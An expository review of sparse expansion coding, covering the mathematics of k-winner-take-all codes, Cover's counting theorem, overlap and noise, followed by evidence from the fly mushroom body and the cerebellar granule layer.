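# Sparse expansion coding: from the fly olfactory circuit to sparse layers in machine learning, and what it does for separability and noise robustness

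## What a sparse expansion does to an input

A sparse expansion turns a short list of numbers into a much longer one in which only a few entries are active. Some brain circuits work roughly this way. In the insect mushroom body, a centre for memory, and in the vertebrate cerebellum, a modest number of incoming fibres connect to a far larger population of cells. Only a small share of those cells respond to any one stimulus, and the population sends its output to a few cells. Parnas, Manoim and Lin (2024), in *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, credit the general idea to theorists of the 1960s and 1970s, who argued that such a layer recodes a dense pattern over few cells as a sparse pattern over many. Computer scientists have since used the same construction for similarity search, novelty detection and classification.

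In many of these systems, the only part that learns is a linear readout, an output unit that takes a weighted sum of the expanded units and compares it with a threshold. Such a unit is easy to train, but it cannot solve many simple tasks when it reads the original input directly. Expanding the input first can make some of these tasks solvable with a weighted sum.

### The two steps

The input is a vector x of d numbers. The first step multiplies x by a weight matrix M with m rows and d columns, where m is much larger than d. Each row holds the input weights of one expanded unit, and Mx gives the drive to every unit. The second step keeps the k largest drives and sets the rest to zero, a rule called k-winner-take-all. In the notation of *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (Asghari, Ram and Sinha, 2026), the result is z = σ(Mx), where σ is the top-k function.

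Some versions pass on the values of the k surviving drives. Others, including the one Dasgupta and Tosh analysed in *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020), keep only their positions, so z contains only ones and zeros. The difference seems to matter little for classification. When Asghari and colleagues replaced the surviving values with ones on 73 tabular classification tasks, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point at every width they tried.

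A fixed threshold can replace the k-winner rule, so that every unit whose drive exceeds it stays active. Doubling x doubles every drive, which leaves the ranking and therefore the k winners unchanged, but more units exceed a fixed threshold. Units with large weights also tend to win for almost any input, which is one reason to fix the length of each row of M. Asghari and colleagues scale both the inputs and the rows to length one, so that each drive depends only on the angle between the input and the unit's weights.

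| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| d | inputs | length of the input vector |
| m | expanded units | length of the expanded code |
| k | active units | units still active after the second step |
| m/d | expansion ratio | expanded units per input |
| f = k/m | coding level | active fraction of the expanded units; a lower f means a sparser code |
| c | synaptic degree | number of inputs wired to each expanded unit |
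| P | stored patterns | inputs that the readout has to classify or remember |

The fly's olfactory system maps about 50 input channels onto roughly 2,000 units, of which the top 5% are active (Sinha and Tosh, 2026, *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations*). This is an expansion ratio of about 40 and a coding level of 0.05.

The coding level describes activation sparsity, meaning that few units are active for each input. Connection sparsity, meaning that each unit is wired to few inputs, is controlled separately. *Online gas classification at the edge* (2026), on recognising gases from an array of sensors, sets each entry of its weight matrix to 1 with a fixed probability p and to 0 otherwise. This gives a synaptic degree of about p × d, while k fixes the activity independently of p.

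### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the standard small example of a task that a linear readout cannot do. The two inputs are each +1 or −1, and the readout should respond only when they differ. Suppose some weights and a threshold θ achieved this. The weighted sums for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) would both have to exceed θ, but each is the negative of the other, so θ would have to be below zero. The sums for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would both have to fall below θ, and these are also negatives of each other, so θ would have to be above zero. Since θ cannot be both, no such readout exists.

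We now expand the input to m = 4 units with weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and keep one winner. The input (1, 1) gives the units activations of 2, 0, 0 and −2, so only the first stays active. Likewise, each of the four possible inputs activates only the unit whose weights match it. A readout with weights −1, +1, +1 and −1 and a threshold of zero then solves exclusive-or. It could also learn any other labelling of the four inputs, because each input has its own readout weight.

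Without the second step, the gain disappears. The four drives are weighted sums of the two inputs, so any weighted sum of the drives is also a weighted sum of the inputs, and no weighted sum of the inputs works. This is true for any number of units, so adding more does not help.

In this example the nonlinearity matters more than the sparseness. If a threshold at −1 replaces the one-winner rule, each input activates three of the four units, all except the one matching the opposite corner. A linear readout can solve exclusive-or on this dense code too. However, two different inputs share two of their three active units under the low threshold, while they share none under the one-winner rule.

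### Dimension and the number of separable patterns

The dimension of the code is a useful summary of what the expansion has done. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the units' activity over all inputs give the variance along each independent direction, and the dimension is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. It equals n if n directions carry equal variance and the rest carry none, and it is close to 1 if one direction dominates.

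The covariance of the four exclusive-or inputs has eigenvalues 1 and 1, so the dimension is 2. The four drives have eigenvalues 4, 4, 0 and 0, so their dimension is still 2 although there are now four units. After the winner-take-all step the eigenvalues are ¼, ¼, ¼ and 0, and the dimension is 3. In general, the covariance of Mx has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, and the dimension never exceeds the number of nonzero eigenvalues. A linear map can therefore raise the dimension only as far as d, by evening out the variances, and the expansion needs a nonlinearity to go beyond d.

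Extra dimensions matter because they set how many patterns a linear readout can sort. Thomas Cover worked out the exact count in 1965. Take P patterns and a readout with N adjustable weights. There are 2^P ways to divide the patterns into two classes, and Cover asked how many of these a readout can produce. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Call the answer C(P, N) and add one more pattern. For some of the old separable labellings, a separating plane exists that passes exactly through the new pattern. Nudging that plane to one side or the other puts the new pattern in either class, so each of these labellings turns into two. Every other labelling turns into one. Forcing a plane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the labellings that double number C(P, N−1). This gives the recursion

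C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1),

and applying it repeatedly yields

C(P, N) = 2 × [ (P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1) ].

We can check the formula on the four exclusive-or inputs (P = 4). A readout on the raw inputs has two weights and a threshold, so N = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two it leaves out are exclusive-or and its reverse. With four expanded units, N = 4 and the count rises to all 16.

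For large N, the formula implies a capacity of about 2N patterns. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) shows that a readout can produce every labelling when P is no greater than N, exactly half of them at P = 2N, and a vanishing share as P grows further. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) plots this transition, which sharpens towards a step as N increases. With 50 weights, about 99% of labellings are separable at 80 patterns, half at 100 and 3% at 120. With 2,000 weights, half are separable at 4,000 patterns, but only about one in a billion at 4,400. On this count, expanding 50 inputs to 2,000 units increases the number of randomly labelled patterns a readout can separate about fortyfold.

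The count assumes that the patterns are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that Cover's result also holds for points mapped into a higher dimension by a nonlinear function, under mild conditions on the function. A linear expansion violates the assumption because its outputs all lie in a d-dimensional subspace, so the capacity cannot exceed 2d. Real data often violate it too. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) split low-dimensional data into components and showed that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any one component spans. If the codes for the inputs that actually occur span only 200 of 2,000 expanded dimensions, the capacity is therefore at most 400 rather than 4,000.

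Dasgupta and Tosh proved a more general result, that a linear readout of a wide enough expanded code can approximate any continuous function of the input. However, Asghari and colleagues point out that the guarantees for random weights need m to grow exponentially with d, and their own bound is uninformative at practical sizes. These theorems are best taken as evidence that the approach has no limit in principle, but they are little help in judging whether a particular layer is wide enough.

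### Overlap

The reason to keep k small comes from overlap, the number of active units that two codes share, and not from the capacity or the guarantee. Two random codes, each with k of m units active, share k²/m active units on average, because each of the k active units in the first code is also active in the second with probability k/m. With m = 2,000 and k = 100, the expected overlap is 5 units, or 5% of each code's active units. With m = 50 and k = 25, it is 12.5 units, or half of each code's active units.

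Overlap matters when learning changes the weights of the active units, because a change made for one pattern also alters the response to every pattern that shares units with it. Consider a simple readout that adds 1 to the weights of the active units for each stored pattern with a positive label and subtracts 1 for each with a negative label. When a stored pattern comes back, it contributes k to the sum, and every other stored pattern adds or subtracts its overlap with that pattern. With random labels these other terms partly cancel, and for P stored patterns their total is typically about √P times the typical overlap. This interference grows as large as the signal at about 340 stored patterns for the sparse code and at about 4 for the half-active code over 50 units. Width alone would not help this readout, since a half-active code over 2,000 units also reaches the limit at about 4.

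This advantage of sparse codes depends partly on how the readout learns. Subtracting each unit's average activity first removes the predictable part of the overlap, and interference then matches the signal at P = m − 1 for any k. Learners that can make this correction benefit from width, so sparseness seems most valuable to those that cannot.

Parnas and colleagues give two objections to a code with a single active cell per stimulus, even though random codes almost never overlap at k = 1 under the k²/m formula. Such a code can represent only as many stimuli as there are cells, and if the one cell fails to respond, the animal misses the stimulus. If each active unit fails independently one time in ten, a code with k = 1 disappears a tenth of the time, while a code with k = 100 loses about 10 units, give or take 3, which a readout can easily tolerate. Overlap between the codes of similar inputs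 can also be useful, because what the readout learns about one input carries over to the other. *Online gas classification at the edge* treats the k-winner step as an approximate kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and uses k to set the kernel's shape.

### Fixed, learned and optimised codes

The description so far applies however the weights in M are set. In the simplest version they are random and fixed, and only the readout learns. Asghari and colleagues found that training M by gradient descent added a median of 3.4 percentage points of accuracy over a random M when m = d, but only 0.13 points when m = 256d, which was no longer statistically significant. This may be because a wide enough random layer already contains units close to the useful directions. They also compared the trained sparse layer with a dense layer of equal width that uses ReLU, which sets negative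 drives to zero. From m = 2d upwards, keeping at most a tenth of the units active lowered accuracy by no more than about 0.7 points. Wider layers could be sparser, and from m = 64d the loss stayed within one point with only 3% of units active.

Sparse coding, as Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced it in the 1990s, is a different operation from sparse expansion. It learns a set of basis patterns from the data and approximates each input as a weighted sum of a few of them. Finding the weights in this sum means solving an optimisation problem for every input, whereas a sparse expansion needs one matrix multiplication and a ranking. The basis patterns also depend on the data, while the weights of a fixed random expansion do not. *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* notes that the statistics of natural images favour a decomposition into edges, whereas random measurements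 need no tuning to the signal. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes Induced by Abnormal Visual Input* uses sparse coding's dependence on the data to predict how the visual cells of animals raised with unusual visual input will differ from normal.

Even optimised codes trade sparseness against fidelity. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) compares four families of models. A deep network preserved the most information about the input, but its code did not get sparser than a certain level, however heavily the training objective rewarded sparsity. Random codes can be extremely sparse but preserve little information. One competitive method came close to the sparsity of a random code and preserved more information, though still less than the denser models.

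### What noise can mean

Claims that sparse expansions are "robust to noise" refer to several different things, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

Noise most often means random corruption of the input. In the winner-take-all code of the exclusive-or layer, adding noise to the input (1, 1) changes nothing as long as both numbers stay positive, because the first unit still wins. If either number changes sign, a different unit wins, and the new code has no active unit in common with the old one. This happens about 4.5% of the time with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each input, and about 29% of the time with a standard deviation of 1.

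If noise in the expanded units is independent from unit to unit, a readout can average it out over the k active units, as in the calculation of failing cells. Averaging removes less of the noise at the input, because that noise reaches many expanded units at once through M. *Sparse RNNs can support high-capacity classification* tests both kinds of noise in recurrent networks, whose units feed back onto one another. The input noise stays constant while the input is on, whereas each unit receives new "dynamic noise" at each time step. The trained networks kept high accuracy over a wide range of both, and those that had memorised fewer patterns tolerated more noise.

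Wrong labels in the training data are a third case. Extra capacity can do harm here because, by Cover's count, a readout with at least as many weights as patterns can fit any labelling, including the mistaken labels. In brains, noise robustness can also mean protecting learning from noise. *Biological Mechanisms for Learning* models smell in a moth, using a sparse layer that keeps upstream noise away from synapses that strengthen when the cells on both sides fire together. Without that filter, learning would amplify the noise.

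An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input chosen to cause an error. For a linear function of d inputs, the worst such change moves the output about √d times as far as a typical random change of the same length, or roughly seven times as far when d = 50. A layer may therefore tolerate heavy random corruption and still fail under a much smaller adversarial perturbation.

A sparse expansion that pulls different inputs apart can also pull apart two noisy copies of the same input. If the copies end up relatively further apart than they started, the expansion has amplified the noise. Reports conflict on which effect is larger. The gas-sensing network, with random weights, produced codes that were less correlated between classes and more tightly grouped within them. Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, found that random weights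 amplify variability in the input, and more so as the code gets sparser, while weights fitted to the clusters in the input reduce it. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a similar trade-off in cells that mix colour, shape and their exclusive-or at random, which together distinguish many combinations but generalise poorly across them. Whether an expansion helps depends on how far apart the classes are compared with the spread of noisy copies within each, and on how the weights and the coding level change both distances.

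## The fly mushroom body

The mushroom body of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is probably the best-understood sparse expansion in any brain. Researchers have mapped its wiring down to individual synapses. They can also record from its cells and switch off single neurons while the fly behaves, so they can test directly whether a sparse code helps an animal tell odours apart.

### The path of an odour

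Odour molecules bind to receptors on the olfactory receptor neurons of the antennae. Most of these neurons carry a single type of receptor, and all neurons with the same type send their axons to the same glomerulus, a small cluster of synapses in the antennal lobe. Parnas and colleagues count 51 glomeruli, while *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* (2020) counts 54. Projection neurons carry the signal of each glomerulus to the lateral horn, which drives innate responses to odours, and to the mushroom body.

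Each hemisphere has about 150 projection neurons, roughly three per glomerulus. In the mushroom body they connect to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, the circuit's expanded layer. A Kenyon cell typically receives input from five to seven projection neurons. The expansion ratio of 40 is the number of Kenyon cells per glomerulus. Counting projection neurons instead would give about 13, but projection neurons from the same glomerulus carry almost the same signal.

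The axons of the Kenyon cells run in parallel through 15 compartments, where they contact output neurons of only 21 types (*The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body*, 2014). Each compartment also contains dopamine neurons, which signal either reward or punishment. Output neurons that promote approach share their compartments with the dopamine neurons for punishment, and output neurons that promote avoidance share theirs with the dopamine neurons for reward. When a fly smells an odour and receives a shock, dopamine weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells onto the approach neurons. The next time the fly smells that odour, the approach neurons respond less, so the fly is more likely to avoid it.

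Each output neuron works much like a linear readout whose weights change with learning. Dopamine reaches every Kenyon cell in a compartment, so a memory is specific to one odour only because dopamine weakens just the synapses of Kenyon cells that are active at the same time. Any other odour that activates some of the same cells also drives the weakened synapses, so the fly may avoid it even though it was never paired with a shock.

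In one set of recordings that Parnas and colleagues cite, an odour activated 59% of the projection neurons on average but only 6% of the Kenyon cells. Two unrelated odours would therefore share about 6% of their active Kenyon cells by chance, compared with 59% of their active projection neurons. Real odours often overlap more than chance predicts, because similar receptor activity leads to similar Kenyon cell activity.

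### How the code becomes sparse

Some of the sparseness comes from the Kenyon cells themselves. *Olfactory Representations by Drosophila Mushroom Body Neurons* (2008) reports electrical recordings from single cells in living flies and identifies three causes. The excitation from a projection neuron fades quickly, few projection neurons connect to each Kenyon cell, and the cell's firing threshold is high. A Kenyon cell therefore fires only when several of its inputs are active at nearly the same time.

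In a simple model, the firing threshold and the number of inputs strongly affect how often a Kenyon cell responds. Suppose each cell has six inputs of equal strength, each input is active with probability 0.59, and the cell fires only if all six are active. The coding level is then 0.59⁶, or about 4%, which is close to the measured value. If five active inputs were enough, it would be 22%. A cell with twelve inputs that still fired at six would respond to 82% of odours. The direction of this last effect matches experiments by Parnas and colleagues, who report that Kenyon cells with added inputs are more likely to respond to an odour, and that flies with such cells are worse at telling similar odours apart.

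The same calculation suggests why a fixed threshold is not enough. An odour that activated 40% of the projection neurons would activate only 0.4% of the Kenyon cells, while one that activated 80% would activate 26%. *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination* (Lin, Bygrave and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem in earlier simulations, where Kenyon cells with only a threshold responded sparsely within a narrow range of settings and otherwise were silent or fired indiscriminately. They responded sparsely to a wide range of odours only when the simulation included inhibition of the whole population.

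In the fly, this inhibition comes from a single neuron in each hemisphere, the anterior paired lateral neuron (APL), whose branches extend throughout the mushroom body. Lin and colleagues established that APL and the Kenyon cells form a feedback loop:

- Activating the Kenyon cells excited APL, and blocking their output abolished APL's response to odours.
- Activating APL almost completely suppressed the Kenyon cells' odour responses, and blocking APL greatly increased them.
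- Blocking any one of the three main classes of Kenyon cells had little or no effect, so APL appears to pool the activity of the whole population.
- Blocking the Kenyon cells did not increase the responses of the projection neurons, which places the feedback inside the mushroom body.

APL is therefore a rough biological counterpart of the k-winner-take-all rule. The more Kenyon cells fire, the more inhibition they receive, and only the most strongly driven cells stay active. The match is inexact because APL's signals fade over about 50 micrometres, while the mushroom body spans about 250. Parnas and colleagues cite an estimate that the median Kenyon cell inhibits itself about 40% more strongly than it inhibits other individual cells. Kenyon cells also inhibit one another directly, through a receptor on their axons. This may explain why blocking APL increases Kenyon cell activity less than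 blocking the output of all Kenyon cells does.

### What happens when APL is blocked

Lin and colleagues then tested whether APL's inhibition matters for learning. Earlier manipulations of APL could also have affected other neurons, so they combined two genetic drivers to label only APL. The method succeeds at random in each hemisphere, so some flies expressed the added gene in both APL neurons, some in one and some in neither. The gene was a temperature-sensitive version of *shibire*. A neuron expressing it works normally at 21 or 22 °C, but at 32 °C the gene interferes with the recycling of the vesicles that hold the neuron's transmitter, and the neuron stops transmitting.

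They first measured the effect on the codes by imaging calcium signals in the Kenyon cells' bodies while the fly smelled seven odours. With APL blocked, each odour activated a larger part of the population, and the patterns for different odours became more correlated. Blocking APL with tetanus toxin instead gave the same result. The analysis used whole images without separating individual cells, so it is good evidence that the codes overlapped more, but it does not show how many cells they shared.

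The behavioural test compared a pair of odours whose codes APL keeps apart with a pair whose codes differ even without APL. The similar pair was two mixtures of isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate, in ratios of 4:1 and 1:4. The dissimilar pair was the 4:1 mixture and δ-decalactone, which drives the receptor neurons only weakly. It evokes 286 spikes per second summed over 24 receptor types, against 2,030 for isoamyl acetate and 1,860 for ethyl butyrate. Imaging showed that blocking APL made the codes for the two mixtures denser and more correlated with each other. The code for δ-decalactone stayed as sparse as before, and its correlation with the code for the 4:1 mixture did not rise.

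The experiment used 694 flies, each tested individually in a chamber 5 cm long. A different odour entered from each end, and the time a fly spent on each side measured its preference. The fly then smelled the 4:1 mixture for one minute while receiving electric shocks, and five minutes later it chose again between the two original odours. The learning score was the increase in the share of time spent with the unpunished odour. The experimenters dissected each brain only after the test, so until then they did not know which APL neurons carried the gene.

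| Odours to tell apart | Flies with both APL neurons carrying the gene, compared with flies with neither | Did the gene's effect depend on temperature? |
|---|---|---|
| 4:1 mixture and δ-decalactone (dissimilar) | Learned equally well at 21 °C and at 32 °C | No (P = 0.53) |
| 4:1 mixture and 1:4 mixture (similar) | Learned equally well at 21 °C, worse at 32 °C | Yes (P = 0.0012) |

The interaction between odour similarity, temperature and the gene was also significant (P = 0.009). The groups compared were fairly small, with 16 to 55 flies each. Flies with only one APL neuron blocked were slightly impaired on the similar pair, but the effect was not statistically significant. Blocking APL also had no significant effect on a second dissimilar pair, 3-octanol and 4-methylcyclohexanol.

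This is strong evidence that APL helps flies learn fine distinctions, and that they can still learn without it. The evidence that APL helps by keeping the codes sparse is less direct, because blocking it simultaneously makes the codes denser and more correlated and increases overall activity. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some effect unrelated to sparse coding could be responsible. They say a definitive test would activate chosen groups of Kenyon cells with different degrees of sparseness and overlap, which was not feasible at the time. APL might also affect learning directly, since Parnas and colleagues suggest that it may regulate the changes at the synapses onto the output neurons.

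In the experiment, overlap between the codes seems to matter more than their sparseness. Blocking APL made the code for the punished 4:1 mixture denser in both tasks, but it impaired learning only when it also made the two codes more alike.

A weaker manipulation, reducing APL's production of its transmitter GABA, raised Kenyon cell activity modestly, left the sparseness unchanged and slightly lowered the correlation between the two mixtures. Other laboratories had found that this manipulation can improve learning with dissimilar odours. Lin and colleagues suggest that a modest increase in activity strengthens the signal to the output neurons without reducing separation much. If this is right, the best amount of inhibition depends on how similar the odours are.

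Behaviour also depends on how a fly encounters the odours. Parnas and colleagues describe experiments in which flies that had learned to avoid one odour also avoided a similar one when the alternative was an unrelated odour, but told the two similar odours apart when they could move directly between them. The transition seems to provide extra information, because some Kenyon cells respond when an odour starts and others when it stops. Lin and colleagues gave their flies this kind of direct choice, so overlap between codes may affect behaviour differently when a fly meets the odours separately.

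### Variability between trials and between cells

The same odour does not activate exactly the same Kenyon cells each time. Parnas and colleagues estimate that 5–10% of the cells respond reliably to an odour and about 20% respond unreliably. *Effects of stochastic coding on olfactory discrimination in flies and mice* (2023) describes a continuum from very reliable to very unreliable cells in both species. Based on simulations, it attributes the variation to noise within the central circuit, possibly in the inhibition that determines which cells fire, rather than in the sensory input.

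Unreliable cells may still be useful. The reliable cells can distinguish dissimilar odours quickly, but two similar odours activate nearly the same reliable cells. The sets of unreliable cells they activate overlap less and so carry information that separates the odours, although the fly benefits from it only after many training trials. Very sparse codes seem more variable in general. Parnas and colleagues cite simulations in which the expanded code varied more between trials when fewer than 10% of the cells responded, so the fly's coding level may make its code less reliable.

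Zhang, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Design principles of the sparse coding network*, examined how the wiring affects this variability. In their model, an odour activates 20 of 50 glomeruli, and a Kenyon cell fires when enough of its inputs are active. Having more inputs makes a Kenyon cell's response more stable when noise disturbs the cell's own threshold, but less stable when noise switches projection neurons on or off. So no single number of inputs is best against both kinds of noise, at least when the threshold keeps the coding level fixed.

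Having several projection neurons per glomerulus helps against both kinds of noise. Direct electrical connections called gap junctions keep the activity of these neurons nearly identical, while each neuron contacts a different random set of Kenyon cells. In the model, the effect of a few wrongly activated projection neurons falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number per glomerulus, so having three cuts it to about a third. The benefit is slight without gap junctions, which keep the total noise from growing as neurons are added. The extra neurons reduce the effect of threshold noise by only about a tenth.

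Kenyon cells also differ in their thresholds and in the number and strength of their inputs. Parnas and colleagues discuss simulations showing that these differences can impair memory, because some cells respond to nearly every odour and others to none. The circuit appears to compensate in part. Kenyon cells with more inputs tend to have fewer synapses per input, which keeps their total drive closer to that of other cells. Kenyon cells also adjust over time. When experimenters kept APL artificially active for four days, the cells recovered some of their activity through weaker inhibition and stronger excitation. They did not compensate for a complete loss of inhibition.

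### Two sparsifying mechanisms under noise

*Seemingly Redundant Modules Enhance Robust Odor Learning in Fruit Flies* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the circuit with spiking neurons and adds two sparsifying mechanisms, separately and then together. Lateral inhibition lets active channels suppress others in the antennal lobe, before the signal reaches the Kenyon cells. Spike-frequency adaptation makes a neuron progressively harder to fire as it keeps firing. The model does not include APL, so it can't be used to assess how APL's feedback performs under noise.

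The network has 50 receptor neurons, 50 projection neurons and 2,000 Kenyon cells, each Kenyon cell with six inputs. Each artificial odour is a list of 50 random numbers between 0 and 1, and each sample of an odour is its list with Gaussian noise added to every number. Training uses 30,000 samples and changes only the weights onto the output neurons. The table gives the accuracy on new samples when the network had to distinguish 1,000 odours.

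| Noise level | Neither mechanism | Lateral inhibition | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 74.6% | 91.9% | 78.3% |
| 0.2 | 72.6% | 74.8% | 78.8% |
| 0.3 | 59.0% | 53.8% | 69.3% |

Lateral inhibition helped most at low and moderate noise, raising accuracy by 17 points at a noise level of 0.1, but it lowered accuracy by 5 points at 0.3. Adaptation helped at every level, and its gain grew from about 2 points without noise to 10 points at 0.3. The pattern was the same with 5,000 odours, where lateral inhibition raised accuracy from 39% to 58% at 0.1 and lowered it from 20% to 17% at 0.3. The two mechanisms together did better than either alone at low and moderate noise, but adaptation alone was best at high noise.

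Lateral inhibition may have reduced accuracy because it exaggerates the differences between channels, including those that come from noise. At a noise level of 0.3, the noise is about as large as the variation between the odours' values. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. When the noise was correlated over time, lateral inhibition instead improved accuracy at every noise level they tried, although the gain shrank to 2 points at the highest.

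These results come from artificial odours and a training method, backpropagation through time, that brains probably do not use. But the ranking of the mechanisms was stable, and changing the random seed typically changed accuracy by less than 1.3 points. In an earlier spiking model with the same two mechanisms, *Circuit and Cellular Mechanisms Facilitate the Transformation from Dense to Sparse Coding* (2020), the codes for different odours became less correlated in the mushroom body but not in the antennal lobe. Both mechanisms also act in the antennal lobe, which suggests that the expansion is responsible for much of the separation between odours.

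### Random and structured wiring

Researchers have disagreed about whether the fly's expansion is random. Caron, Ruta and colleagues (2013), in *Random convergence of olfactory inputs in the Drosophila mushroom body*, traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells back to their glomeruli. Each cell received a different, apparently random combination of inputs, which showed no relation to odour tuning, anatomy or development.

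Simulations suggest that random wiring helps the mushroom body classify odours when receptor responses are noisy. *Disorder and the Neural Representation of Complex Odors* simulates Kenyon cells with eight random inputs each and a coding level of 15%, and trains a readout to sort odour mixtures into two arbitrary classes. Any 150 of the cells were enough to classify 230 mixtures almost perfectly. When groups of Kenyon cells were made to favour certain glomeruli, accuracy fell only slightly without noise, but the loss grew substantially as the receptor responses became noisier. Structured wiring concentrates the input's power in fewer directions, which makes the most active Kenyon cells more variable.

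Zheng, Li and colleagues later used electron microscopy to map the connections between projection neurons and Kenyon cells in a whole fly brain, in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* (2022). They found that projection neurons that respond to food odours converge on the same Kenyon cells more often than chance would predict. This is probably because their axons branch close to one another, so nearby Kenyon cells tend to connect to several of them. In simulations, the observed wiring discriminated odours less well than random wiring, except when the signals came only through these favoured channels. The review *Drosophila olfaction* (2022) treats the finding as a refinement of the random account, since only part of the wiring departs from chance.

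Structure may be worth this drawback if it helps flies to generalise. Parnas and colleagues suggest that it makes odours from similar natural sources easier to treat alike. In line with this idea, *Restructuring of olfactory representations in the fly brain around odor relationships* reports that the similarities between odour responses in the mushroom body were consistent across flies, differed from what a random network would produce, and matched how often odours occur together in natural sources better than they matched the odours' chemistry. However, consistent responses do not always require consistent wiring. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, found that output neurons can respond alike in different flies even when the inputs to Kenyon cells are random, because each output neuron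 pools many Kenyon cells.

The number of inputs per Kenyon cell also varies between flies. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* (Schlegel, Yin et al., 2023) compared two adult brains, one with 1,917 Kenyon cells in the hemisphere examined and the other with about 2,590 per hemisphere. Most of the difference came from one type of Kenyon cell, which was almost twice as numerous in the second brain. Cells of this type received input from an average of about 8.8 types of projection neuron in the first brain and 5.8 in the second. In a model of the circuit, the optimal number was also lower when there were more of these cells. The inhibition each cell received from APL fell along with its excitation, so the balance stayed similar.

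Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, tested how much the exact wiring matters with a model built from the complete wiring diagram of a fly larva. The model takes its connection strengths from synapse counts and fits no parameters for individual neurons. Responses to different simulated odours had an average correlation of 0.831 in the projection neurons and 0.675 in the Kenyon cells. APL was switched off, so the Kenyon cells' threshold and the pattern of connections onto them were enough to make the responses less similar.

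Therianos then rewired the connections from projection neurons to Kenyon cells 30 times, keeping each neuron's number of connections the same, and compared how much the expansion raised the dimension of the code. The real wiring raised it by a factor of 1.42 on average over three runs, well within the spread of the rewired versions, which averaged 1.37. In one run the real wiring had beaten all 30 rewired networks, but Therianos withdrew the claim that the exact wiring mattered after averaging over all three. Without the threshold, the expansion reduced the dimension to 0.66 of its value in the projection neurons.

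This supports the view that a generic expansion with a threshold produces most of the separation between odour codes, but the control has limits. It compared dimension, not correlations, so it does not show directly that rewired networks decorrelate odours equally well. It also kept the number of inputs per cell fixed, and the larva has only 153 Kenyon cells across both hemispheres. A correlation of 0.675 is still high, so APL could separate the codes further, as the experiments in adult flies suggest it does.

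## The cerebellar granule layer

The vertebrate cerebellum coordinates movement and learns motor skills. Its input layer is organized like the mushroom body, with small neurons called granule cells as the expanded units. Marr (1969), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, and Albus (1971), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Function*, independently proposed that the granule cells separate overlapping patterns before the output neurons learn from them. Most of the evidence since then comes from calculation and simulation, because a direct test requires recording a large share of the granule cells in one area at once.

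### Mossy fibres, granule cells and Purkinje cells

Mossy fibres carry signals to the granule layer from muscles, joints, skin, the balance organs and the cerebral cortex. Each mossy fibre swells at many points into terminals called rosettes, and each rosette contacts the dendrites of 12 to 20 granule cells. A granule cell has about four short dendrites. Each ends at a different rosette, almost always on a different mossy fibre, so the synaptic degree c is about 4.

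The axon of a granule cell rises towards the surface, splits in two and runs for about 1.5 mm in each direction as a parallel fibre. It contacts about 300 Purkinje cells, the only output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. Each Purkinje cell also receives a single climbing fibre from the brainstem, which delivers the teaching signal in Marr's and Albus's theories. Inhibitory Golgi cells take input from both mossy and parallel fibres and suppress the granule cells, much as APL suppresses the Kenyon cells.

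For one Purkinje cell in the rat, the usual figures are about 209,000 granule cells and 7,000 mossy fibres. Marr inferred the second figure by assuming 200,000 granule cells with an average of 4.5 dendrites each, or 900,000 connections, and estimating that each nearby mossy fibre accounts for about 150 of them. That gives 6,000 fibres, which he raised to 7,000 to allow for fibres at the edges. Tyrrell and Willshaw (1992) used about 13,000 fibres when they simulated Marr's theory at full scale. The expansion ratio is therefore about 30 on Marr's estimate and about 15 on theirs.

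Other ratios in the literature are based on different counts. Albus put the number of granule cells per mossy fibre at 100 to 250 or more, since one fibre branches widely and serves many Purkinje cells. *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding* (Billings, Piasini and colleagues, 2014) reports 2.9 granule cells per rosette, based on cell densities measured in rats. Within a ball of tissue 80 micrometres wide, nearly every rosette belongs to a different fibre, so each is a separate input, but over the larger territory of a Purkinje cell, many rosettes carry the same signal.

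### Marr's codons and Albus's perceptron

Marr called any subset of the active mossy fibres a codon. A granule cell fires when the codon it samples is active, so each active granule cell represents a combination of fibres. If two inputs activate equal numbers of fibres and share a fraction w of them, a random group of R active fibres from the first input is also fully active in the second with a probability close to w^R. The two granule codes therefore share only about w^R of their active cells.

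With R = 4, two inputs that share half of their active fibres share 6% of their active granule cells. This overlap rises to 41% for inputs that share 80% of their fibres and 66% for inputs that share 90%. The layer therefore separates moderately similar inputs much more than very similar ones. The same formula applies to two noisy copies of one event, so if noise replaces a tenth of the active fibres, about a third of the active granule cells change.

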